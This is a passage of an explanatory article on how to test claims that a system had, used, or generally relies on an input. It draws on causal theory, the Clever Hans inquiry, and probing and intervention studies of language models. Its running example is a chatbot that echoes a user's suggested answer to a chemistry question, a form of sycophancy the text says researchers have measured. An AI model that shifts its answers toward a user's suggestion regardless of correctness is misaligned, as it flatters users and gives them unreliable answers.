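# Staged evidence for claims about a system's behaviour: availability, intervention and replication

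## What does it mean to say that an input is available, is used, or matters in general?

An explanation of why a system responded as it did usually points to something the system read, saw or heard. The explanation may claim that this information was available to the system, that the system used it in producing the response, or that information of that kind affects the system's responses in general. These claims differ greatly in strength, and evidence for one does not establish the next, so each needs its own test. Staged evidence means testing the claims one at a time and wording the conclusion to match what the tests support. Experimental psychologists were doing this more than a century ago. Today much of the work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by a process too complicated to follow by reading the code.

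Suppose a user asks a chatbot a multiple-choice chemistry question and adds, "I think it's B." The chatbot answers B. It may have followed the user's suggestion, and researchers have measured how often chatbots do this, but it might also give the same answer without the suggestion. The user's remark is an *input*, meaning any piece of information that reaches, or might reach, the system. The answer B is the *response*, and the chemistry question is an *item*, meaning one question, prompt or scenario used to test the system. An observer can make three claims about them.

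| Claim | Wording it permits | Rival explanation it excludes | Rival explanation it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | "The chatbot had the suggestion when it answered." | The remark never arrived, or arrived in a form the chatbot could not read. | The chatbot would have answered B anyway. |
| Use | "The suggestion made B more likely on this question." | The chatbot answers B just as often without the remark. | Something peculiar to this question produced the effect. |
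| Generality | "Suggestions like this shift answers to questions like this." | The effect belongs only to the questions first studied. | The effect stops at the edge of the kind of question sampled. |

These rows are easy to confuse in ordinary English. "Influenced", "relied on" and "because of" all assert use, but people write them when their only evidence is a transcript in which the suggestion is followed by a matching answer. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes checking for such mismatches by asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The brief is mostly about inflated claims of ability. For example, good arithmetic scores support the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but give little support to the claim that it is intelligent. The same questions work equally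 well for claims about causes.

### How the claims depend on one another

A chatbot can use an input only if the input is available to it. If the software trimmed a long conversation and cut the user's remark before the chatbot received it, rewording the remark could not have changed the answer. An available input may still go unused, since a chatbot can receive a remark and answer exactly as it would have without it. A chatbot may also use an input on some items but not on others. For example, if it is close to evenly split between B and C on the chemistry question, a remark favouring B may change its answer, while the same kind of remark has no effect on a sum it can do.

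A little notation makes this exact. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and the thing to compare is a probability. For item i, let p_i(1) be the probability that the chatbot gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is present, and p_i(0) the probability when it is absent and everything else is the same. The effect on that item is

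d_i = p_i(1) − p_i(0).

An input is used on item i when d_i is not zero. A general claim is about many items at once. The simplest kind is about the average of d_i over a stated population of questions, of which the tested items are a sample. If that average is not zero, the input must be used on at least one question in the population. But an input can be used on every question and still have an average effect of zero. For example, a suggestion might move the chatbot towards the suggested answer on half the questions and away from it by the same amount on the other half.

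Since use implies availability, a clean demonstration of use establishes both. A separate test of availability is useful when an experiment finds no effect. If the chatbot answers B in 58 of 100 runs with the suggestion and in 57 of 100 without it, it may have received the suggestion and given it no weight, or the suggestion may never have reached it. In the second case, the experiment compared two identical conditions and provided no evidence about how the chatbot treats suggestions. Someone who wants to know whether users can sway the chatbot therefore needs to check separately that the suggestion arrived in usable form, because the two counts are not enough to tell these cases apart.

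### What counts as a controlled intervention

To test whether a system uses an input, an experimenter has to change that input and leave the rest alone. Philosophers have worked out what leaving the rest alone requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories on which a cause is, roughly, something that can be manipulated to change its effect. Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993) based their version on the free action of an agent. The entry gives reasons for thinking that free action is too weak a foundation, then turns to the notion of an intervention, which is central to James Woodward's 2003 account.

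For Woodward, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in a reproducible way. The weight falls on what qualifies as an intervention, and he sets four conditions:

- The intervention causes the change in X.
- It takes over control of X, so that whatever normally sets X no longer does.
- It affects Y, if at all, only by way of X.
- It is independent of anything else that affects Y by another route.

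Nothing here requires a human hand. A power cut could qualify.

In the chemistry question, if the experimenter only collects conversations in which users happened to suggest B, the users still control X, and they may suggest B mostly when B is correct. Inserting or deleting the remark at random solves this problem. The condition experimenters break most easily is that the effect must run only through X. Deleting "I think it's B" also makes the prompt shorter and less chatty and removes one mention of the letter B, and any of these changes might change the answer. The usual remedy is a *matched control*, a comparison change of the same kind and size that lacks the content under test. Here it could be a remark of equal length and tone that endorses no answer. A *controlled intervention* is then a deliberate change to one input, or to one internal state of the system, while everything else relevant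 stays fixed.

Woodward's definition requires only that *some* intervention on X would change Y. A single clean intervention that changes Y therefore establishes use, but one that leaves Y unchanged rules out only the particular change the experimenter tried. A chatbot that ignores "I think it's B" might still change its answer in response to "My professor told me it's B."

### Pearl's levels, and why the top one is not replication

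The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) pairs these with seeing, doing and imagining, and gives everyday examples. A doctor who wants to learn about a disease from a symptom has a question of association, written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x is observed. Whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache is a question of intervention, written P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone set x deliberately. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened had I acted differently, given what I did and how it turned out.

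Data from a lower level are generally not enough to answer a question from a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observation alone does not determine the answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals. In a log of the chatbot's conversations, for example, the answer B may be more common where users suggested B. This pattern would appear if the suggestions influenced the chatbot, but also if many users and the chatbot tended to get the chemistry right independently, even if a software fault had removed every suggestion before it reached the chatbot. An association between an input and a response therefore does not establish even that the input was available.

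The step from intervention to counterfactual is subtler. Suppose the chatbot answers B in 70 of 100 runs with the suggestion and in 40 of 100 without it. Ignoring sampling error, the suggestion raised the probability of B by 30 percentage points, but this doesn't establish whether it made the difference in any particular run that ended in B. If the suggestion never prevents B, 40 of the 70 runs would have ended in B anyway, and the suggestion caused B in the other 30. But the suggestion might cause B in some runs and prevent it in others. At the extreme, all 30 runs that didn't end in B would have done so without the suggestion. Only 10 of the 70 would then have ended in B anyway, and the suggestion caused B in the other 60. The suggestion could therefore have made the difference in anywhere from 30/70 to 60/70 of the runs that ended in B, or about 43 to 86 per cent. *Bounding Causal Effects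 and Counterfactuals* (2025) deals with such cases, where the data confine a value to a range but cannot determine it exactly.

An input was *used*, as defined here, if changing it alone would have changed the response or its probability. This covers two readings, and an observer should say which one they mean. "The suggestion made B more likely" is a claim about an intervention, while "The chatbot said B this time because of the suggestion" is a counterfactual claim about one run. The same experiment supports the second claim less well than the first.

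Pearl's counterfactual level differs from replication. A counterfactual asks how a single case would have gone under another condition, whereas *replication on new items* repeats a test, with its design frozen, on items that played no part in developing it. A study can do either without the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a researcher can predict refusal from a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), that shows an association, but not that this part of the model produces refusals. If altering the activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows an effect under the conditions tested, which may not hold for new kinds of attack. Establishing that a certain alteration would have made the model refuse a particular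 request it had granted would show something about that request only. Joshi and colleagues treat whether any of these findings transfers to other conditions as a further question, which causal theorists call transportability.

### Clever Hans

A complete case comes from Berlin in 1904. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, owned a horse named Hans that answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Hans appeared to add, read, spell and know the calendar. Trickery by the owner looked unlikely, because other people got correct answers in his absence. In September, a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported finding no tricks or unintended signals of any familiar kind. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then took over the experiments.

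Many inputs were available to Hans. He could see the cards and objects in front of him, and he could see and hear the questioner. Newspaper readers also proposed smell, body heat and thought-waves. Watching more performances could not show which of these Hans used, because the problem, the questioner's knowledge of the answer and the questioner's behaviour were all present together in ordinary performances.

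In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) first tested whether the horse needed the questioner to know the answer. He showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8 per cent of 49 such tests, against 98 per cent of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the card. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the experimenters repeated each sum knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31. Pfungst interleaved the two conditions, so tiredness or an off day could not explain the failures.

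The card was in plain view in both conditions, but it did not guide the tapping. No one could show that a horse could read it, and an input must be more than present to be available in the full sense. Whatever guided the tapping came from a person who knew the answer, but it was still unclear which of the horse's senses detected it.

Pfungst then tested Hans in blinders. He stood beside the horse, out of its view, and asked for a number, then stepped forward into view and asked again. Because Hans wore the blinders both times, discomfort could not explain a difference in the results. Hans strained to see the questioner, so Pfungst kept a separate category for tests in which he could not tell whether the horse had seen him.

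| | Questioner out of view | Undecided | Questioner in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large blinders | 6% of 35 correct | 18% of 11 correct | 89% of 56 correct |
| Small blinders | 24% of 25 correct | 72% of 39 correct | 82% of 44 correct |

Tests with large blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. Earlier tests with small blinders had seemed to find no effect because nobody checked whether the input was still available, and often it was. Von Osten used the small blinders after trying a slate held before the questioner's face and then a bolster on the side of the horse's head. They projected at an angle, and Hans could often look round them. When it was undecided whether Hans had seen the questioner, von Osten counted the test as one without sight. On that count Hans was right in roughly 34 of 64 tests, and one would conclude that he could manage without visual signs. A Berlin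 newspaper did report that he still answered correctly in blinders.

Popular retellings tend to merge the two experiments. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives 6 per cent as the success rate when von Osten did not know the answer. In the book, that figure comes from the tests in which the horse wore blinders. The error matters because the knowledge tests show that the horse got the answer from a person, while the blinder tests show that he got it by sight.

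Hans was responding to tiny movements by the people questioning him. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to watch his foot, and he began to tap. When he reached the expected number, they jerked their heads slightly upward, and he stopped. Pfungst put von Osten's jerk at a fifth of a millimetre at most. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who directed the inquiry, admitted that he had not believed a horse could perceive movements that a circus manager missed. He had mistakenly judged whether the signal was available to Hans by whether people could see it.

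The questioners might have jerked their heads because the horse had stopped, so Pfungst had observers time both movements with stopwatches. For himself and another regular questioner, the traveller Schillings, the head nearly always moved first; the timings for von Osten were much less clear. Pfungst got better evidence by producing the signal on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave the same result. In Woodward's terms, Pfungst had controlled the movement independently of its usual cause, the questioner's expectation of the right answer, and the tapping followed the movement.

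The effect varied from one questioner to the next. Hans responded more or less readily to about forty people, but before Pfungst befriended him, Hans was dependable only with von Osten and Schillings. To find out whether the involuntary movements were peculiar to the people around the horse, Pfungst moved to a laboratory and played the horse himself. Twenty-five new questioners, including small children, each concentrated on a number while he tapped with his hand and watched for a sign to stop. None of them knew what he was looking for, and all but two made the same kind of movement. Another experiment copied a different trick, in which Hans fetched a cloth of a named colour. Six people in turn concentrated on one of five sheets of paper, and Pfungst picked the right one in 82 per cent of trials by watching their eyes and heads, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. When they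 swapped roles, the others picked correctly 77 per cent of the time, which makes it hard to attribute the result to one gifted observer.

These replications support the general claim that people concentrating on an answer tend to give it away through signs that another person can learn to read. They do not support an equally general claim about horses, because Pfungst had only one horse and lost access to it once the December report appeared, before he could repeat all the tests he wanted to.

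## How can an observer show that an input was available?

"Available" can mean that an input was in the material supplied, that the system could use it, or that an observer can read a trace of it from the system's internal state. An input can be available in one sense but not another, as with the number cards shown to Clever Hans.

An observer needs an access record to show that an input was in the material supplied. For a chatbot, this is a log of the exact text the software passed to the model. The conversation on the user's screen is not enough, because the software may not have passed all of it on. If the system searches files itself, the record has to list which files it opened and what text was returned. Such a record shows whether the input was delivered, but not whether the model could use it, since a remark may arrive garbled or in a language the model handles badly.

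An observer can show that an input was available by asking a question that only the input answers, then asking it again with the input removed from the prompt. In the chemistry example, the observer could ask "Which option did the user suggest?" and vary the suggested letter from prompt to prompt. If the chatbot can name the right letter only when the remark is present, it had access to the remark. Strictly speaking, this tests use, but almost any system with access to the remark would use it to answer this question. The test doesn't show whether the remark affected the chemistry answer. If the chatbot fails to name the letter, the result is harder to interpret, because a model can have access to a planted string and still not repeat it.

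An observer can also test a method by removing one of its sources of information. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined methods in which one language model describes another model's activations in words. A typical task was to name a country's currency from the activations of a model that had read the country's name. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two methods averaged 0.64 correct over six categories. The same model also averaged 0.64 when given only the original text and the question, without any activations. With Ministral 8B, the text-only version scored higher, at 0.68 to 0.61. On these tasks, a correct description may come entirely from the input text and the describing model's own knowledge.

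### How a probe works

The usual instrument for finding a trace inside a model is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from the model's activations. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, describe the standard procedure. Applied to the chemistry example, it would run as follows:

1. Write many questions, each with a remark favouring A, B, C or D at random, and label each item with the suggested letter.
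2. Run the model on every prompt and save its activations at one layer (one of the model's successive stages of computation) and one token (a word or piece of a word). Each prompt then gives a list of numbers, h, often several thousand long.
3. Divide the items into a training set, a set for choosing between versions of the probe, and a test set.
4. Train the probe on the first set, leaving the model itself unchanged. A *linear* probe gives each letter a score that is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, then turns the scores into probabilities.
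5. Pick the best layer and settings on the second set, and measure accuracy on the test set.

Keeping the training and test sets separate matters because researchers often train many probes. One probe for each combination of 30 layers and 10 settings makes 300, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. To avoid this, *Why2Speak* (2026) chose its layers using only the training data.

### Control labels and selectivity

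A probe is itself a learner, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the model's activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how serious this problem is. Their probes read the part of speech of English words from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They then defined

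selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random control labels.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent respectively, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's similar accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling of words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

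Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity penalises probes for memorising, which is a large part of knowing a language. They would use the most accurate probe available. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. It reports a method that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests had suggested that the method itself learned little. If a representation clearly identifies each word, any labelling of words is easier to memorise. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a probe's accuracy, but it does not show that the property is missing from the representation.

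*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, presents selectivity as a standard check. The control labels need to fit the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same position. The real probes still beat it by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

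### Why "the information is in there" is almost trivial

We can show with a short argument that the chatbot's activations had to contain information about the suggested letter, so reading the letter from them with a selective probe would not be a discovery about the chatbot.

Let T be the suggested letter, S the whole prompt and R the activations after the model has read it. The mutual information between T and R is

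I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. With four equally likely letters, H(T) is 2 bits. The prompt states the letter outright, so I(T; S) is also 2 bits.

Processing cannot add information, a result known as the *data processing inequality*. Since the model computes R from S alone, I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two prompts produce the same activations, one could in principle work out S from R, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R) as well, and the two quantities are equal. The activations then contain all 2 bits about the suggestion, even if the chatbot gives the suggestion no weight. Pimentel and colleagues used this argument to show that the activations of BERT, another early language model, hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does.

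*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts give different activations in standard models of the kind behind chatbots, except for a set of parameter values that has probability zero. The distance between two prompts' activations is a very smooth function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set, and it is easy to construct one setting where it isn't zero. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activations. The proof treats activations as real numbers, but computers round them, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out. The result covers even untrained models with random parameters, so a model doesn't need training to hold the information in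 its prompt.

The argument is limited because these models process text from left to right, so the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point. Activations from before the user's remark therefore contain only information that was already in the earlier text.

Information can also be present but very hard to extract. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to reconstruct 10-token prompts from the activations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Their method recovered 66.9 per cent of prompts exactly at its standard settings and 97.5 per cent with a longer, wider search, which took 27.5 seconds per token. Probes do not run a search like this. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare an encrypted document with the plain version. Both carry the same information about the document's topic, but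 a reader without the key can use only the plain one. They therefore measure *usable* information, meaning what a stated family of probes, such as all linear ones, can extract. A probe result is always relative to the family of probes used.

### What activations add to a baseline

A probe needs to be compared with a classifier that sees only the text, because the prompt's wording may already contain the information the probe finds. In *Why2Speak*, probes predicted whether a model would intervene or abstain. Before the model had reasoned, they did only slightly better than a classifier that used the prompt's words, so most of their success came from what the wording already revealed. After the reasoning, they did much better than the text classifier. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to identify which capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on requests with misleading wording.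 The probes were right 79.09 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for two text-only classifiers.

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can mislead when the activations and the baseline capture different information. Suppose nine words in ten have only one possible part of speech. A baseline classifier given only the word gets all of those right and guesses half of the rest correctly, for a score of 95 per cent. If the activations record the part of speech of the ambiguous words and nothing else, a probe on them might score 28 per cent. The difference is then −67 percentage points, even though the activations supply the information the baseline lacks.

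*Conditional probing* corrects this by giving the baseline to both probes. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline B joined to the activations R, and another on B joined to a row of zeros, and take the difference:

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Perf is the researcher's chosen measure of performance. In the example, the activations' real contribution is 100 − 95 = 5 points. When Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, the first layer's lead over the second on parts of speech shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02, because much of that lead had come from the identity of the word.

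Activations may add little to a strong baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts whether a model's answers to physics questions are sensitive to a shortcut. Its probe beat a word-count classifier by 0.11 in AUROC. But adding activations to a combination of predictors that did not use them raised AUROC only from 0.705 to 0.772, and the 95 per cent interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137. The data, from 135 families of related questions, are therefore compatible with the activations making either a useful contribution or no contribution.

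### *Before the Choice*: a test that failed, and its repair

Probing is more interesting when the prompt doesn't state the target and the model would have to work it out. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a model about to choose between two routes holds readable information about the one it will reject. Each prompt described a small symbolic world, with rules leading from state to state along two separate routes and rewards at the ends. The model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, answered A or B. A probe had to identify the second state on the unchosen route from six candidate labels, using the activations just before the answer.

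Sion had already discarded one target, the final state of the unchosen branch. In all 300 pilot worlds, it was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any route. He also checked that Gemma could do the task. It chose correctly in 60 of 60 short worlds and in 48 of 60 of the longer worlds used in the main test. Three other models failed this check.

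Sion preregistered the test, fixing the probe, the baselines and the pass mark before looking at the test data. The worlds came in pairs that had the same best choice but differed in the unchosen branch, and the probe scored only if it was right in both. Guessing would succeed on about one pair in 36, a score of 0.028. The probe scored 0.020 on 293 pairs, and a probe trained on shuffled targets scored the same. A baseline using seven features of the text plus the model's observed choice scored 0.195, and the 95 per cent interval for its lead over the probe ran from 0.129 to 0.220. The preregistered claim that the probe would beat every baseline therefore failed.

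Later checks on the development data showed that the probe was at fault. It compared the activations with a fixed vector for each label, computed outside the prompt, and could not reliably identify even states named in the prompt. Sion replaced the fixed vectors with *contextual keys*, the model's own activations at the places where it read each label. Paired accuracy rose to 0.688, but the task had a flaw. Only two states lay at the second step, one on each branch, so a control that identified the chosen state and named the other scored 0.818. A probe could therefore seem to read the rejected route while using only information about the chosen one.

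Sion then rebuilt the worlds so that the unchosen branch forked into one path to a reward and another to a dead end. The paired world swapped the two destinations, and the probe had to identify which path led to the reward. In the main version, the model read the two labels before it reached the rules that differed, so the contextual keys could not differ between the worlds. Sion confirmed that the keys were bit-for-bit identical.

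This design puts a ceiling on any decoder that sees only what stays the same. Call the two candidates u and v, where u is correct in the first world and v in the second. The decoder receives the same choice, candidates and keys in both worlds. If it follows a fixed rule, it must give the same answer twice. Answering u is right in the first world and wrong in the second, and answering v is the reverse, so it is right in at most one world of the two. If it answers partly at random, let q be its probability of answering u and r its probability of answering v, with q + r ≤ 1. Over the pair, its expected accuracy is

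½q + ½r ≤ ½.

A system that receives the same input in two worlds cannot guess which world it is in more than half the time, as long as its random choices carry no information about the world. If it reliably scores above 0.5, it must be using something that changed between the worlds. Likewise, if two chemistry prompts differ only in whether the user suggests B or C, a classifier that reads only the question cannot name the suggested letter more than half the time.

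A probe score above 0.5 would still not show that the model had traced the rejected route in advance. The activations before the answer come after the changed rules, so they might carry those rules in a form the probe can use. The score also would not show that the information affected the choice.

Scoring by pairs can also make a probe without information look successful. Such a probe gets both worlds right half the time if its answers always differ between the two worlds, in a random order. Sion had first assumed a quarter, and in simulations of this case the original rule gave a false positive every time. Before collecting the data, Sion switched to accuracy per world, for which the chance level is 0.5, with a significance test that treats each family of related worlds as a unit.

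### What a failed detection can show

Sion classed the first run of the repaired test as inconclusive, although its score of 0.479 looks like a clear negative. The probe had failed the *positive control*, a target that a working instrument should be able to detect. It had to identify the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates, and it scored 0.399 against a pass mark of 0.80. Since the probe failed on this easy target, little can be concluded from its result on the hard one.

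With more training data, and a layer selected by its performance on the positive control, the probe scored 0.886 on new families. It also identified the rewarded path on the chosen branch with 0.756 accuracy. On the unchosen branch it scored 0.521, and a probe with no information would do at least this well about 18 per cent of the time (p = 0.18). This result is exploratory, because Sion never ran the repaired test on a sealed set of new worlds.

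A positive control is most convincing when it resembles the target in difficulty and in the information available to the probe. The score of 0.756 came from all kinds of worlds, including ones where the contextual keys could differ and help the probe. Only 26 families allowed a check on the chosen branch with identical keys. The probe scored 0.712 there, but Sion selected this subset after seeing the data. There is therefore only weak evidence that the probe could have found the rejected path under the conditions of the main test.

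Even a sensitive instrument can miss a small effect if there are too few items. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For independent two-way predictions, the number needed to detect an accuracy of 0.5 + δ is roughly

n = 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 2.5 per cent and 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent. An accuracy of 0.60 needs about 200 predictions, and an accuracy of 0.52 about 4,900. Related worlds are not independent, so they count for less. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 families would have a power of only about 0.35 if the true advantage were 0.02, and decided not to run it. Had the advantage been real, such a test would still have missed it about two times in three.

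The interval around a null result shows which effects remain possible. For the unchosen branch, it ran from 0.480 to 0.557, which counts against a large advantage for this probe at this layer but leaves a small one quite possible. The result does not extend to other layers or more flexible probes, and it cannot show that the activations lacked the information. The prompt determined which path led to the reward, so by the data processing argument the activations after it did too. A failed probe supports, at most, the claim that a certain kind of probe, shown to work on comparable targets, could not extract more than a stated amount of information.

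An access record is better than a probe for showing that an input never reached the system. If the log of everything the chatbot received contains no suggestion, then none was available. The log must cover every route into the model, including search results and any memory of earlier conversations.

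## Why does an available input not count as a used one?

After a model reads a prompt, its activations contain nearly everything in the prompt, including details as small as commas, so finding information there doesn't show that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers have read a piece of information from a model's activations, then removed or replaced it, and often found that the output didn't change.

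Two papers from 2020 showed that information can be available in a language model without being used. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified tense from one such network with 82.79 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. It scored 82.93 per cent on a network of the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary text. Much of the tense information came from word vectors, lists of numbers representing each word, which had been produced by earlier training. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, the scores fell to 63.07 and 63.75 per cent, still above chance and almost equal.

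Another task required only comparing the first letters of two strings, with an irrelevant *c* inserted into half the strings at random. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance. Training rewards correct answers, and a network can carry extra information without getting more answers wrong. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether the language model BERT uses the grammatical information in its activations. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from the activations, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could beat always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction step. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

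| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.34% | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.53% | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 94.00% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but deleting that information did not lower the model's accuracy. Parts of speech and names were about equally easy to detect, yet deleting parts of speech lowered accuracy three times as much as deleting names. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much the model's accuracy fell after deletion, although a sample of six is too small to detect any but a very strong correlation.

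BERT may still use phrase boundaries despite this result. In this version of the test, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, deleting information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in layers before the point of deletion, and the method removes only information that a linear classifier can detect.

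### Matching brackets

It is hard to say what information a model needs to predict English words, but easier for brackets, because their rules are fully known. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). The last bracket opened must be the first one closed. To predict a closing bracket, a model therefore needs to identify the most recently opened bracket that is still unclosed, called the *top of the stack*.

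The researchers looked for the top of the stack and two other quantities. *Depth* is the number of brackets currently open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example. *Distance* is how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs. A probe identified the top of the stack perfectly. In four harder versions of the task, a linear probe accounted for between 71 and 89 per cent of the variation in depth. Distance was only weakly readable, with a correlation of 0.35 between predicted and true values in the basic model.

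Sharma and colleagues then intervened. They measured accuracy on bracket pairs at least ten positions apart, which was nearly perfect to begin with.

- Deleting the depth direction from the activations had no effect in the harder versions.
- Deleting the two directions most closely aligned with distance had no effect in the basic model, while deleting two random directions cost about 20 percentage points on average.
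- Blocking one attention link cost about 97 points in the harder versions. Attention is the step in which a model gathers information from earlier positions, and this link ran from the point of prediction to the top of the stack. Blocking a random link cost 1.4 points.

A system can use information from one place and hardly use the same information from another. The top of the stack could be read perfectly from both the activations and the attention links, but deleting the copy in the activations did far less damage than blocking the link.

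Depth and distance may still matter earlier in the computation. When the researchers deleted eight probe-aligned directions from the numbers that determine where attention goes, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.778 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that the attention step probably uses these directions. The probes were trained on the output of the final block, where deleting information is too late to affect attention. The evidence therefore shows only that the prediction does not need those directions at the point of deletion, not that the model never uses depth or distance.

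### Finding a digit

A probe can also suggest a complete and plausible account of how a model solves a problem, and the account can be wrong. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number. Each prompt gave a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from zero at the right. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 10 and D = 1, we get 255/10 = 25.5, which rounds down to 25 and leaves a remainder of 5. The answer is 5, the tens digit.

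Three separately trained models averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of number and base absent from their training data. A model following the formula might compute B^D, then N/B^D, then round down and take the remainder. Linear probes found these intermediate values at the position where the model reads D. The probes' R², the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, was 1.00 for B^D and 0.96 for N/B^D, both before and after rounding. Predicting the same values directly from N, B and D gave only 0.25 and 0.50.

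But much of this information was already readable in untrained networks. For the values involving N/B^D, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives a reason for caution. If a network records only the moves in a board game, a capable probe could still learn the rules and work out the position itself.

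Darade and Thorat tested what the model passed from the D position to the positions where it wrote the answer. They ran a second prompt, called the donor, and replaced what the answer positions received from D with the donor's version. If this route carried N/B^D, changing N in the donor should change the answer. For example, a donor with N = 275 has the quotient 27.5, so the model should answer 7 instead of 5 when working on 255.

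| What differed in the donor | Model kept its original answer | Model gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | – |
| B only | 100% | – |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer positions therefore received the digit position through this route, but no information about N or B that affected the answer. Blocking the route in layers 4 to 9 (counting from 0) left accuracy at 99.75 per cent, but blocking it from layer 1 onwards reduced accuracy to 35.06 per cent. The probe score for the quotient was highest at layer 2, so the best-scoring layer was a poor guide to where the route mattered most.

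A search for a small set of attention routes that could preserve most of the models' accuracy found largely separate paths for N, B and D, which met only at the answer positions. With about a fifth of the candidate links left in place, the models still got 93.40 per cent right. Other sets of links might work equally well. Darade and Thorat did not fully work out what happens at the answer positions, so the model might still compute a quotient there. Their experiment rules out that it computes the quotient at the D position and sends it on by the route they tested.

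### Counting objects

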